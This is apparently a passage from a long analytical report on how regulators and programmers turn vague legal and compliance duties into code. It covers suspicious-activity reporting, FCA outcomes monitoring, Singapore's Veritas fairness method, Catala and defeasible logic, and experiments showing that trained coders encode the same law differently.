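FinCEN prefers to start from criminal cases and look back. Of the investigations that IRS Criminal Investigation opened that year, 88.6% had a main subject who appeared in a Bank Secrecy Act filing. About four-fifths of those cases, or about 71% of all the cases, involved a suspicious activity report, but only about one case in ten began with one. These figures are closer to recall than to precision, and they cover only the crimes that investigators found. They don't show how many of the 4.8 million reports concerned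 people who had done nothing wrong.

FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 91% of those who query the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN notes that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the survey measures whether officials like having the data, and that they will naturally prefer more information to less. This objection to the survey is fair, but it doesn't apply to the figures on investigations.

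Banks learn little from any of this about which of their alerts were right. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* points out that reviewers judge a report's quality largely at the time of filing, by whether the writing is clear and the bank ticked the right boxes. A bank can score well on those measures for years without finding out whether its reports helped anyone.

Raising the dollar threshold would remove only some suspicious activity reports. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a FinCEN analysis of the effect of doubling the reporting thresholds for 2018. Automatic reports of large cash transactions would have fallen by 65%, but suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

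FinCEN (2026) proposed in April that supervisors should treat a firm's anti-money-laundering programme as "effective" if the firm sets up the required parts and implements them "in all material respects". A firm would fall short, for example, if its monitoring system missed "material volumes or types of transactions". This would define "effective", but the definition depends on "material", which is another vague standard. The proposal encourages firms to consider machine learning and generative AI but does not require any technology. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), FinCEN would also take a bank's responsible use of such tools into account when considering enforcement.

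### Good outcomes under the UK's Consumer Duty

FinCEN gives banks a list to start from. The Consumer Duty, set by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers in four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. But each firm has to work out what a good outcome is for its own products and how to detect a bad one.

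The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), published in July, reviewed how firms turn broad duties into warning signs, using board reports, information requests and a survey of 56 firms. The better firms first described what customers should experience when they join, use the service and leave, and only then chose measures such as complaints or missed service standards. Weaker firms started with numbers they already had, such as conversion rates, and treated them as evidence of good outcomes. But a high conversion rate shows only that people bought the product, and they may not have needed it.

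One firm that sells high-risk products built an indicator of financial vulnerability by comparing customers' net deposits with their declared income. Suppose two customers each declare an income of £30,000 and have each deposited £20,000. One is retired with large savings, and the other has borrowed the money. The indicator gives both the same score. The firm therefore individually reviewed everyone who scored above a threshold, also looking at their declared wealth and trading history. It closed the accounts of customers who had borrowed to trade, and checked on the welfare of some who made frequent deposits.

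Many firms could not explain their thresholds. One set thresholds for complaints, client retention and two other measures but could not consistently say what they were based on. Other firms based theirs on their own past performance, which is easy to defend but can make poor service look normal. The FCA praised a firm that reviewed such targets at least once a year and sometimes set them above its past results.

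Firms are also using AI for this work. UK financial promotions must be "clear, fair and not misleading", and one firm piloted an AI tool that flags communications likely to confuse or mislead different groups of customers. The tool produces a comprehension score, a risk matrix and suggested improvements. The firm tried it on a handful of communications it had already tested on people, and reported a "high average match rate" with the earlier findings. This is weak evidence because the sample was very small. Also, if nine out of ten communications are clear, a tool that approves everything would match the human findings 90% of the time. The FCA suggests that smaller firms could use AI as an additional check on key communications, alongside human review.

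In another firm, an AI chatbot looks for keywords that may indicate a vulnerable customer and sends those cases to a team that prioritises them. The indicator changes how the firm treats the customer before anyone has reviewed the case, although the consequence is mild. After the firm introduced and expanded its chat service, the average time to a first response fell from 22 hours to under two minutes. This faster response is a real improvement for customers, but it doesn't show how many vulnerable customers the keywords miss, such as someone who mentions a bereavement in words that aren't on the list.

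A third firm found that its software recognised gambling payments inconsistently. It refined its rules and recorded a 12.8% improvement in the accuracy of its payment categories. The FCA does not give the accuracy before or after the change, so the remaining error rate is unclear.

### Singapore's fairness principles and Veritas

Singapore's financial regulator helped write an assessment method and left the choice of numbers to firms. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is also the central bank, published principles for the use of AI in finance. Under one of them, AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify those decisions. Both "disadvantage" and "justify" are open to interpretation.

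The authority then worked with banks, technology companies and other partners in a consortium called Veritas, which published a method for assessing fairness in 2021. Assessors first describe what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then examine the data and the model for unintended bias, measure any disadvantage, justify the use of personal attributes such as age or sex, and review how the firm will monitor the system. Veritas later extended the method to the authority's other principles and released open-source software for parts of it.

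The most difficult choice is how to measure disadvantage. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, and 800 applicants in group A and 600 in group B would repay a loan. In each group, the bank approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and rejects everyone else, so it approves 720 people in group A and 540 in group B.

The gap is zero if fairness means that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval whatever their group, but 18 percentage points if it means that the two groups have the same approval rate. Software can calculate both figures, but somebody at the bank has to decide which one represents "disadvantage" and how large a gap needs a justification. The first measure is also hard to calculate because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

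A Veritas assessment produces measurements and written reasons for people in the firm to consider, with no universal pass mark. The consortium published case studies on uses such as credit scoring and marketing. These show banks how to carry out an assessment, but they can't establish how often assessors would approve an unfair system.

### Supervisors' own AI tools in 2026

Supervisors have begun to use AI on the firms they oversee. In June 2026, the FCA's chief executive argued in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that AI is developing faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA must rethink how it works. By October, a draft speech covered in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) proposed more specifically that AI agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while specialists keep the difficult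 judgments. Banks divide the work of reviewing alerts in the same way, but here the regulator would receive the alerts.

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that other authorities are already using AI to monitor financial exposures and communication. At a conference in Paris, the executive directors of the EU's anti-money-laundering authority and its securities markets authority discussed their ambitions for AI and the obstacles to them (Paperjam, *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*). Supervisors quoted in Central Banking's *AI 'toys' must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) want AI tools built into their institutions' work, which means balancing agility with strong data and governance.

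Supervisors have published little about how often these tools are wrong. They face the same base-rate problem as banks. If serious misconduct is rare among the firms a supervisor watches, most of the firms its software flags will have done nothing seriously wrong. The harm to those firms depends on how the supervisor responds. An unnecessary question from an inspector takes up some of a firm's time, but a public investigation can drive away its customers.

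## How do rules written as code handle terms they cannot define?

Rules as code is more ambitious than a bank's monitoring rules, which only approximate the duty to report suspicious transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act. It translates the legal provisions themselves, so the translator has to decide how to handle every vague term. Programmers have faced this problem since the 1980s and have four main ways of handling such terms, all of which leave some judgement to a person.

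### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

The best-known early attempt is a program from Imperial College London that works out whether somebody is a British citizen. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of the 1981 Act into a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can run. In simplified form, their first rule was:

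*x* is a British citizen **if** *x* was born in the UK **and** the birth was on or after the day the Act came into force **and** a parent of *x* was a British citizen or settled in the UK on that date.

Other rules replaced legal concepts such as "settled" with simpler ones, until the program needed only facts that a user could supply, such as a date of birth. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months, without expert legal help. The version that ran on the team's small computer had about 150 rules, out of roughly 500 for the whole Act.

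The Act also does not define some of its phrases, including "having reasonable excuse" and a requirement of good character. These phrases occur only at the lowest level of detail, so the team could build everything above them first. The simplest treatment was to assume the vague term applied and include that assumption in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The team treated ministerial discretion similarly, by adding a condition that the Secretary of State had decided to use it.

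Programmers have since designed languages for law, including Catala, which Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced in *Catala*. A lawyer and a programmer write the code together, next to the text of the law. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Catala lets programmers keep that arrangement, as Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) describe in *CUTECat*.

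*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes what happens when such a program runs. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its result. If two apply, it returns a conflict error, which may reveal an ambiguity in the statute. If none applies, the program uses the general rule when that rule's own condition is true. Otherwise it returns an empty result, which may reveal a gap.

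Catala has mostly been used for taxes and benefits. It helped uncover a bug in the official software that calculates French family benefits. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026), the project has completed proofs of concept with France's family benefits agency and its tax authority. In the Netherlands, officials use RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that a computer can execute. Tax law suits these languages because it consists largely of calculations and has fewer open terms than most law, as Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) point out in *Machina Pauliana*.

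### Rules, exceptions and priorities

Many legal provisions impose duties rather than calculate anything. Defeasible deontic logic is a formal system for such provisions, and Australian researchers have used it to encode traffic rules, among others. "Defeasible" means that an exception or a stronger rule can override a rule. "Deontic" means the logic deals with what people must, may and must not do.

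This invented provision is short enough to encode in full:

> (1) A company that discovers a data breach must report it to the regulator within 72 hours.
> (2) A company with a reasonable excuse may report later.
> (3) Subsection (2) does not apply if the breach exposed medical records.

The programmer first writes an if-then rule for each subsection, with the conditions on the left and the conclusion on the right. **O** marks an obligation and **P** a permission:

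- *r*₁: data breach ⇒ **O**(report within 72 hours)
- *r*₂: data breach, reasonable excuse ⇒ **P**(not report within 72 hours)
- *r*₃: data breach, medical records ⇒ **O**(report within 72 hours)

Prohibitions need no extra machinery, since forbidding an act is the same as obliging people not to do it.

An obligation to report on time contradicts a permission not to, so *r*₁ and *r*₂ conflict whenever a company has an excuse. The programmer resolves the conflict by stating which rule is stronger. Here *r*₂ > *r*₁, because subsection (2) is an exception to subsection (1), and *r*₃ > *r*₂, because subsection (3) is an exception to subsection (2).

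A conclusion follows if at least one rule with all its conditions established supports it, and every rule for the opposite conclusion either has an unestablished condition or loses to a stronger rule that applies.

Suppose a retailer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that somebody has copied its customers' email addresses. It reports the breach at 5 p.m. on Thursday, 80 hours later. The employee who files such reports has been in hospital since Tuesday. A colleague could have filed it but did not know about the deadline.

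If the retailer has no reasonable excuse, only *r*₁ applies, and the retailer has broken the rule by reporting eight hours late. If it has an excuse, *r*₂ also applies and defeats *r*₁, so the late report is lawful. If the stolen data had included medical records, *r*₃ would have defeated *r*₂ and restored the obligation even with an excuse. If the programmer had not stated that *r*₂ is stronger than *r*₁, the program would reach no conclusion about a company with an excuse, because the logic does not resolve conflicts between rules unless they are ranked.

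The encoding also determines who must prove an excuse, which the provision leaves open. If nobody enters anything about an excuse, *r*₂ lacks a condition, so the obligation stands and the program reports a violation. In effect, the company has to prove its excuse. That may be the law's intent, but a lawyer should decide, and here the result follows from how the logic treats missing facts.

Sergot's team met the same difficulty. Their program treated an exception as false if it could not show that the exception applied, which usually worked. But the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the program could not identify the parents, it could not show that either of them qualified, so it would conclude that neither did and deny the child citizenship, the opposite of the Act's intended result. The team avoided this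 by having the user answer the question about the parents directly.

### Four treatments of a "reasonable excuse"

The logic works the same way whatever "reasonable excuse" means, so the programmer still has to decide how the program will determine whether the retailer has one. The table applies each of the four treatments to the retailer's late report.

| Treatment | What the programmer writes | Result for the retailer |
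|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | A yes-or-no field for "reasonable excuse" | Depends on the answer |
| Define the term narrowly | An excuse is a fire, flood or power cut at the company's premises | Violation |
| Branch over several meanings | An excuse means either that nobody could have sent the report, or that the person responsible was unexpectedly absent | Violation on the first meaning, none on the second |
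| Represent arguments | Sudden illness is a reason to find an excuse, and failing to brief a deputy is a reason not to | One argument each way |

Asking a person whether a legal term applies preserves the term's full breadth, because that person can consider anything a court would. Boven and colleagues chose this design for a Catala encoding of a Dutch bankruptcy provision that lets the official in charge of a bankruptcy undo some earlier transactions that harmed creditors. For example, a director might buy the company's car a few months before the bankruptcy and pay by cancelling a debt that he says the company owes him. The code works through the conditions and dates, while a person supplies whether the sale was voluntary, whether it harmed the creditors, and whether the people involved knew or should have known that it would. The dates also needed some interpretation, because the team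 had to decide which day falls one year before 29 February, and chose 28 February.

The yes-or-no field does not record the reasons for the answer. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon imagines a benefit for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". If the user confirms that a house is hard to heat, the program grants the benefit. But deciding whether the house is hard to heat is the difficult part, and common sense may not be enough. The courts might, for instance, have held that any home with an occupant over eighty counts as hard to heat. The program's output is the same whether the user has studied the case law or guessed.

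A narrow definition lets the program run without a person and give every company the same answer on the same facts. But Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot rejected this approach in a 1988 paper on open texture. Replacing "hard to heat" with the size of the heating bill, for example, imposes an interpretation that the courts may not share. A pensioner in a draughty house may have a small bill because she cannot afford to turn the heating on. They also rejected giving the term a probability or a degree of truth, because nobody could sensibly choose the numbers.

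A definition is less risky if it lists some cases that meet a term without ruling out others. The programmer could specify that a flood at the company's premises is an excuse and send all other explanations to a person. Sergot and colleagues had considered something like this for the Nationality Act, using rules of thumb based on past cases, but left it out to keep the program simple. If the programmer instead treated the list of excuses as complete, the retailer would learn that it had violated subsection (1), but not that the only reason was the programmer's choice of definition, which left out illness.

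Branching keeps several interpretations open at once. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to encode parts of the Italian Criminal Code in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which one program can have several solutions, each a consistent account of the case. Italian law distinguishes snatch theft, where the thief uses force on an object, from robbery, where the force is against a person. The distinction depends partly on how closely the object was attached to the victim's body, but there is no objective scale for measuring this. The program therefore contains a "choice rule", which lists several levels of attachment and produces a separate solution for each.

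If new evidence, such as a photograph, shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, the user can add a constraint that rules out solutions whose attachment levels contradict it. The paper's sample constraint appears to do this backwards. It removes levels below 2, but a later example gives level 4 to earrings fastened tightly to the ears, so low levels seem to mean loose attachment, which is what the photograph supports. A lawyer reading the code could easily miss this kind of error.

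Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge can reasonably accept a result that holds in every solution, but should look further into one that holds in only a few. In the data breach example, a flood that stranded the whole staff would be an excuse under both meanings in the table, while simple forgetfulness would not. Only cases like the retailer's depend on which meaning is right. Unlike the first two treatments, branching shows when the vagueness affects the result.

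However, the program can only cover meanings that someone has listed, and it doesn't show that an orthodox reading is more plausible than an eccentric one. The number of solutions also grows quickly. Three open terms with four possible meanings each can produce 4³ = 64 combinations.

The fourth treatment is the one that Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed. Lawyers on each side of a case argue about whether an open term applies, and an adjudicator decides between them. Their program would contain reasons for and against applying the term, derive every argument it could from the facts, and leave the user to choose the better one. For the retailer, the two reasons are:

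- *a*₁: responsible employee suddenly ill ⇒ reasonable excuse
- *a*₂: no deputy briefed ⇒ no reasonable excuse

Recording the arguments on each side preserves the disagreement and the reasons for it. A compliance officer who sees both arguments knows what to investigate, such as whether a company of that size would normally have a deputy. But the record doesn't show how much each reason should count, and it omits any argument that nobody thought to write down.

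The programmer must also stop the program from reaching a result while the disagreement is unresolved. In standard defeasible deontic logic, *a*₁ and *a*₂ cancel out if neither is stronger, so the program does not establish an excuse. One of the conditions of rule *r*₂ is then unmet, so *r*₁ applies and the program reports a violation by the retailer, even though the arguments were evenly balanced. Someone who reads only the final result will not know that there was a disagreement.

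Bench-Capon and Sergot hoped that programs would eventually choose between the arguments on their own, which would require a computable account of what makes an argument persuasive. Researchers have since proposed ranking arguments by the social values they promote or by what courts preferred in past cases. Looking back after 25 years, Bench-Capon found that this work had produced useful insights but had not settled what makes an argument persuasive.

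### Does the code only move the problem?

One objection is that the encoding leaves the hard part to whoever supplies the inputs. A person could easily apply the 72-hour limit with a clock. The retailer needs to know whether illness is a reasonable excuse, and a yes-or-no field does not help decide that.

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same boundary in tax software, the most successful example of computational law: "the rules compute, and the interpretation at the edges does not." Illegal results still occur, mostly because people manipulate how real events are assigned to accounting categories, and rarely because of the arithmetic. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a similar view among Australian commentators, who think that only prescriptive rules are easy to encode and that a person has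 to decide wherever the law calls for judgement.

The usual reply is that isolating the term that needs judgment makes that judgment visible. If "reasonable excuse" is a separate input, a reviewer can find out who decided it, ask for the reasons, and change the input to see whether the result changes. When an official decides the whole case at once, or a single score covers everything, a reviewer can't easily tell whether a mistake came from the deadline or the excuse.

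The Dutch bankruptcy program gives this reply some support. Boven and colleagues had language models supply the inputs for ten cases, most of which a law journal had published because they were legally interesting. The program's result matched the court's verdict in six or seven of them, depending on the model and settings. Because the inputs were separate, the team could also see where the mistakes were. The models did well on whether a transaction was voluntary but very badly on what the parties knew or should have known, where at most 16% of their "yes" answers were right. Ten hard cases are too few for precise error rates, but the difference is large enough to show which input most needs a lawyer's attention.

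The separation also limited the effect of one mistake. A model generated the claim that the law presumed knowledge because the transaction took place within a year of the bankruptcy, but the transaction was in 2005 and the bankruptcy in 2009. The Catala code compared the dates and rejected the presumption.

The code could not do the same for harm to creditors. In one case, two models gave opposite answers citing the same earlier judgment, and Catala would have accepted either. Boven and colleagues note that different errors in reasoning can lead to the same wrong verdict, and a yes-or-no value does not show which error occurred. A visible input is therefore useful only if it comes with a written reason that somebody reads. If a company's software fills in "no excuse" by default for thousands of late reports, the judgement is as hidden as it would be in any other program.

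### Does open texture defeat formalisation?

Heydari and Leowald disagree with the more radical objection that open texture is so common in law that code can deal only with trivial questions. They propose a system in which a language model translates law into an extended version of Catala and a separate program checks the result. In their view, open texture does not defeat the project if either of two assumptions is true.

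One assumption is that a meaningful part of the law, such as deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules, leaves no room for competing interpretations. In these areas, the checker can guarantee that the answer follows from the encoded rules. This assumption is easy to accept, since missed deadlines alone account for 28% of malpractice claims in the cited figures from an American insurer of lawyers.

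The other assumption is that a program can check some features of even an open-textured analysis. One example is a test that US courts use to decide whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on commerce between states. The test's five factors include whether the activity is economic and whether its link to commerce is too remote. In the encoding, each factor must have a value of "supports", "opposes" or "neutral", with a written justification. The checker verifies that the analysis covers all five factors in the right order and does not contradict itself, but it cannot verify that a particular activity is economic.

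Such a check would catch an analysis that skips a factor, but the required structure is an interpretation of the law. In Heydari and Leowald's encoding, a regulation of non-economic activity fails regardless of the other factors. The Supreme Court was more cautious in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), saying it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. The checker could therefore reject an argument that a court might accept.

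Heydari and Leowald call the general problem the specification gap. They acknowledge that if the program encodes the wrong rule, the checker will verify a wrong conclusion. They would narrow the gap by testing the code on worked examples from legal commentaries, generating further test cases automatically, and having experts review the code beside the statute. They have not yet compared the system with other legal AI, so their case for it is theoretical.

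They also expect the unsettled part of the law to shrink as courts decide more cases. Once a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger people in the park, the ruling also settles the case of a motorised scooter that poses the same danger.

But the boundary can also move the other way, as one of their own examples shows. In 1992 a US appeals court held that a floating construction platform was not a vessel, and it later treated that decision as settling the status of a dredge. The Supreme Court reversed the dredge ruling in 2005, holding that the dredge was a vessel. A programmer who had replaced the question "Is it a vessel?" with a fixed "no" for dredges would have had to change the code, even though the words of the statute had not changed.

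## Do trained people translate the same text in the same way?

Every way of encoding a legal provision leaves some decisions to the person who writes the code. A few small experiments suggest that trained people don't usually make the same decisions, so it may matter who writes it. People can agree fairly well on which words need interpretation once they have compared notes, but they write very different encodings, even of a plain speed limit.

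### Agreeing on which words are open

*The challenge of open-texture in law* measured agreement among 26 participants. In the main experiment, 20 law students from Maastricht University worked in pairs on parts of four European texts, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student read about 5,000 words and listed the open-textured ones, using four guiding questions, such as whether a word lacks a single numerical threshold or carries a value judgement. The students then saw their partner's list and said which words they accepted.

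After this second round, the average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.70. For example, two annotators, A and B, might each read the same 100 clauses and flag the ones that contain an open term.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| A does not flag | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 88 clauses (24 + 64). Because each of them flags 30%, chance alone would produce agreement on 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Kappa is therefore

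(0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.71.

Even at this level, A and B disagree about 12 of the 36 clauses that at least one of them flagged.

In the first round, when the students worked alone, the average kappa was only 0.24. In the example, A and B would get about that score if they both flagged the same 14 clauses and each flagged 16 that the other did not. The 0.70 therefore measures how readily students accepted a partner's suggestions, not how often they found the same words themselves. Some may have recognised a word they had missed, and others may have just deferred to their partner. The researchers tried to rule out careless agreement by comparing the reasons students gave in the two rounds. They concluded that the reasons had stayed similar, but the p-values they report, all below 0.01, would normally indicate a difference.

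The students also rated how open each word was on a scale from 1 to 5. When both partners had listed a word, their ratings differed by 1.1 points on average in the first round and 1.3 in the second. The researchers consider this high agreement, but two people choosing ratings at random would differ by only 1.6 points on average.

A small team can probably identify which clauses contain an open word, which may be all a regulator needs. A list compiled by four people marked 59.9% of the clauses in the four texts as open, while the list from the 20 students marked 65.9%. Kappa between the two sets of clauses was 0.75. Agreeing on clauses is easier than agreeing on words, since two lists can mark the same clause because of different words.

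The regulator would still have to decide how much agreement to require. The researchers marked 48% of the GDPR's clauses as open using the 106 different words that pairs of students independently agreed on. If they had used all 761 words that any student listed, they would have marked 74.8% of the clauses.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Translating a provision is much harder than finding the open words in it. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Alice Witt and others as evidence that coders with similar legal training can encode the same text very differently. In late 2020, Witt's team had three legally trained research assistants translate parts of Australia's *Copyright Act 1968* into Turnip, a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic. A Turnip coder mostly defines "atoms",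 statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program", and combines them into if-then rules.

In the first week, the coders worked alone on the exceptions that allow "fair dealing" with somebody else's work, for purposes such as research, criticism or satire. The second week began with a two-hour meeting at which they agreed on key atoms. They then worked alone again, this time on the sections that set out a copyright owner's rights and what infringes them. They had up to seven and a half hours to code each week.

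The team measured the similarity of two encodings by dividing the number of atoms they shared by the average number of atoms per encoding. If one coder wrote 40 atoms, another wrote 60, and 10 were the same, the similarity would be 10 / 50, or 20%. The team measured rules in the same way. It then measured the encodings again after cleaning them by hand, which included standardising capital letters and verb tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

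| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the difference in the first week came from spelling and grammar, since cleaning alone raised the similarity of atoms from 4% to 40%. After the meeting, similarity roughly doubled in the cleaned figures but rose thirteenfold in the uncleaned ones. The meeting may not explain all of the doubling. The team changed the sections between weeks so that the coders would not become too familiar with the text, and the fair dealing exceptions may be harder to encode consistently. The sample was also small, since three coders give only three pairs to compare.

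Rules matched less often than atoms because two rules match only if all their atoms match and the coders arranged them in the same way. If each atom had an independent 57.6% chance of matching, all the atoms in a five-atom rule would match only about 6% of the time (0.576⁵).

A more serious problem is that comparing the text of two encodings doesn't reliably show whether they mean the same thing. One coder might write "if A or B, then C", while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The two encodings always give the same result, but they have no rule in common.

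Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a difference matters. The Act gives owners a right over the commercial rental of recordings of a literary work "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program". Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a statement that the exception overrides the general rule. The team regarded both as valid. But in standard defeasible deontic logic they can give different results if nobody has entered whether the work is a computer program. The single rule applies only if someone has established that the work is not a computer program, while the general rule applies unless someone has established that it is one.

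Other differences clearly changed the legal meaning of the code. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. One of the three coders wrote these matters as ordinary facts rather than obligations, so a program based on that version could not report that a decision-maker had ignored one. One coder also combined "research or study" in a single atom, while another separated them. An Australian court had considered the two activities separately, so the single atom could hide a distinction that decides a case. The similarity score treats these differences the same as differences in wording, so the team also compared the code with the courts' approach to interpretation.

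The coders marked many vague phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgment", with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. Two coders could write the same atom for that phrase and still disagree about which newspaper articles it applies to. Much of the variation in the table therefore arose before anyone had tried to settle what the vague words mean.

### 52 programs for one speed limit

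Speed limits ought to produce much less variation than copyright law. Speeding is a strict liability offence, which means drivers are liable whatever they knew or intended. According to the blog Practical Ethics, it would therefore seem straightforward for an algorithm to compare each driver's speed with the limit and decide who is liable.

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this by asking 52 programmers to write code that enforces speed limits automatically. All the programmers had exact data on the car's speed and the limits, but their programs issued different numbers of tickets (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the set-up. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the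 task. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while another received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

Comparing a speed with a limit takes one line of code, but a program that issues tickets must also decide what counts as one offence. Imagine a car that records its speed every second on a road with a 60 mph limit. During one trip, the driver travels at 63 mph for three separate periods of two minutes, which produces 360 readings above the limit. Here are four ways to count them:

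| What the program treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 360 |
| Every continuous period above the limit | 3 |
| Any trip with a reading above the limit | 1 |
| Only speeds more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

The West Point students had to make this kind of choice. Some, especially those who had to follow the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would, since officers usually tolerate speeds of 5 to 10 mph over the limit.

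A speed limit leaves these details open because officers have rarely needed them. An officer with a speed gun takes a reading, decides whether to stop the driver, and writes one ticket. With continuous data, someone also has to decide how many offences the driver has committed, and the speed limit doesn't specify how to count them. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), points out that an algorithm requires people to make all such contextual decisions in advance. For example, somebody had to choose the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow.

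After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself. The programmers were computer science students, so some of the variation between their programs may have come from a lack of legal knowledge.

### Does it help to add a lawyer?

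Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether legal knowledge would help. Fifteen teams each built an online tool to tell people which of their debts a US bankruptcy would cancel. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. All worked from the same short extract of the Bankruptcy Code, which covers debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, family support such as alimony, and obligations to repay educational benefits. Bankruptcy cancels the educational debts only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

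Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so that part of the task had a clear answer. Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each kind of team. Several computer scientists thought people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan, and built that into their tools. Other tools showed no more questions once a user reported owing child support, so someone who also had student loans got no advice about them.

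Several of the law students explained the structure correctly to their partners, but the written instructions didn't preserve it. One law student's flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. In another team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The computer scientist replied that any problem must be in the outline of questions they were working from, and the team didn't change the tool.

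Courts use different tests for "undue hardship." Most federal appeals courts use the Brunner test, which requires debtors to show that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that their situation is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two appeals courts use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. The teams handled the phrase in five ways.

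| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer science teams | Teams with a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the phrase and let the user decide | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left out the exception | 1 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests stricter and more precise | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

None of the computer science teams recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous. All the law students did, but most narrowed it because they thought a computer needed a clear boundary. Many replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. Two teams merged the two tests, which no court has done. Legal training changed how the teams handled the phrase, but five of the six mixed teams still produced a tool harsher than the courts.

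The law students were at least more cautious about their work. None of the six would let a court use their tool to decide cases, while 15 of the 19 computer scientists would. Most people in both groups were willing to put their tool on a legal advice website.

These results don't show that lawyers are generally unhelpful. There were only six mixed teams, so the difference between one correct tool in six and one in nine is too small to support a conclusion. The participants were students or recent graduates, and every team finished within four and a half hours. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to a hackathon or a small charity's project, and warn against applying the results to companies that test and refine their software for years.

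### Consistency through a single decision-maker

Burdon and colleagues had more time and a commercial partner. In 2021 they began to encode an Australian law that requires firms to design financial products for particular groups of customers and to state who those customers are. Three legally trained coders first translated the provisions literally, without consulting any other source. When the wording did not lead to a single answer, they added the problem to a table of ambiguities.

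Such a table can grow quickly. Burdon and colleagues mention a two-sentence provision from earlier research whose sentence structure alone allowed 48 readings. For the financial law, the researchers collected material on each ambiguity, and their partner, the software firm Realta Logic, decided how to code it. The firm relied mainly on guidance from the Australian regulator and its own experience of what businesses need.

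The coders also had to decide how finely to divide the text. One section covers conduct that has caused, or is likely to cause, loss or damage to a class of people. A coder could write this as one atom or as four, with separate atoms for actual loss, actual damage, likely loss and likely damage. The team decided to split a phrase only if keeping it whole would make the code legally inaccurate, for instance if "loss" and "damage" had different legal meanings. The courts had not yet interpreted the new law, so the team had to judge this itself.

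The law also requires firms to keep several kinds of information about how they distribute a product. The coders wrote a separate duty for each item, but they could have written a single duty to record "information". If a firm must record three items and has recorded only two, it has met 67% of its duties under the first encoding and none under the second. A regulator that ranked firms by the share of duties they had met would get different rankings depending on the encoding, although the firm's legal position would be the same.

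Giving one firm the final decision made the code consistent but did not make the firm's reading authoritative. The regulator's guide explains how the regulator understands the law, but Australian precedent holds that such guidance has no legal effect. Burdon and colleagues accept that other teams might reasonably choose differently, and ask coders to state which approach they took. If two banks bought software from two such teams, each program could be consistent and still give a different result on whether the same product complied.

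### What counts as the correct answer?

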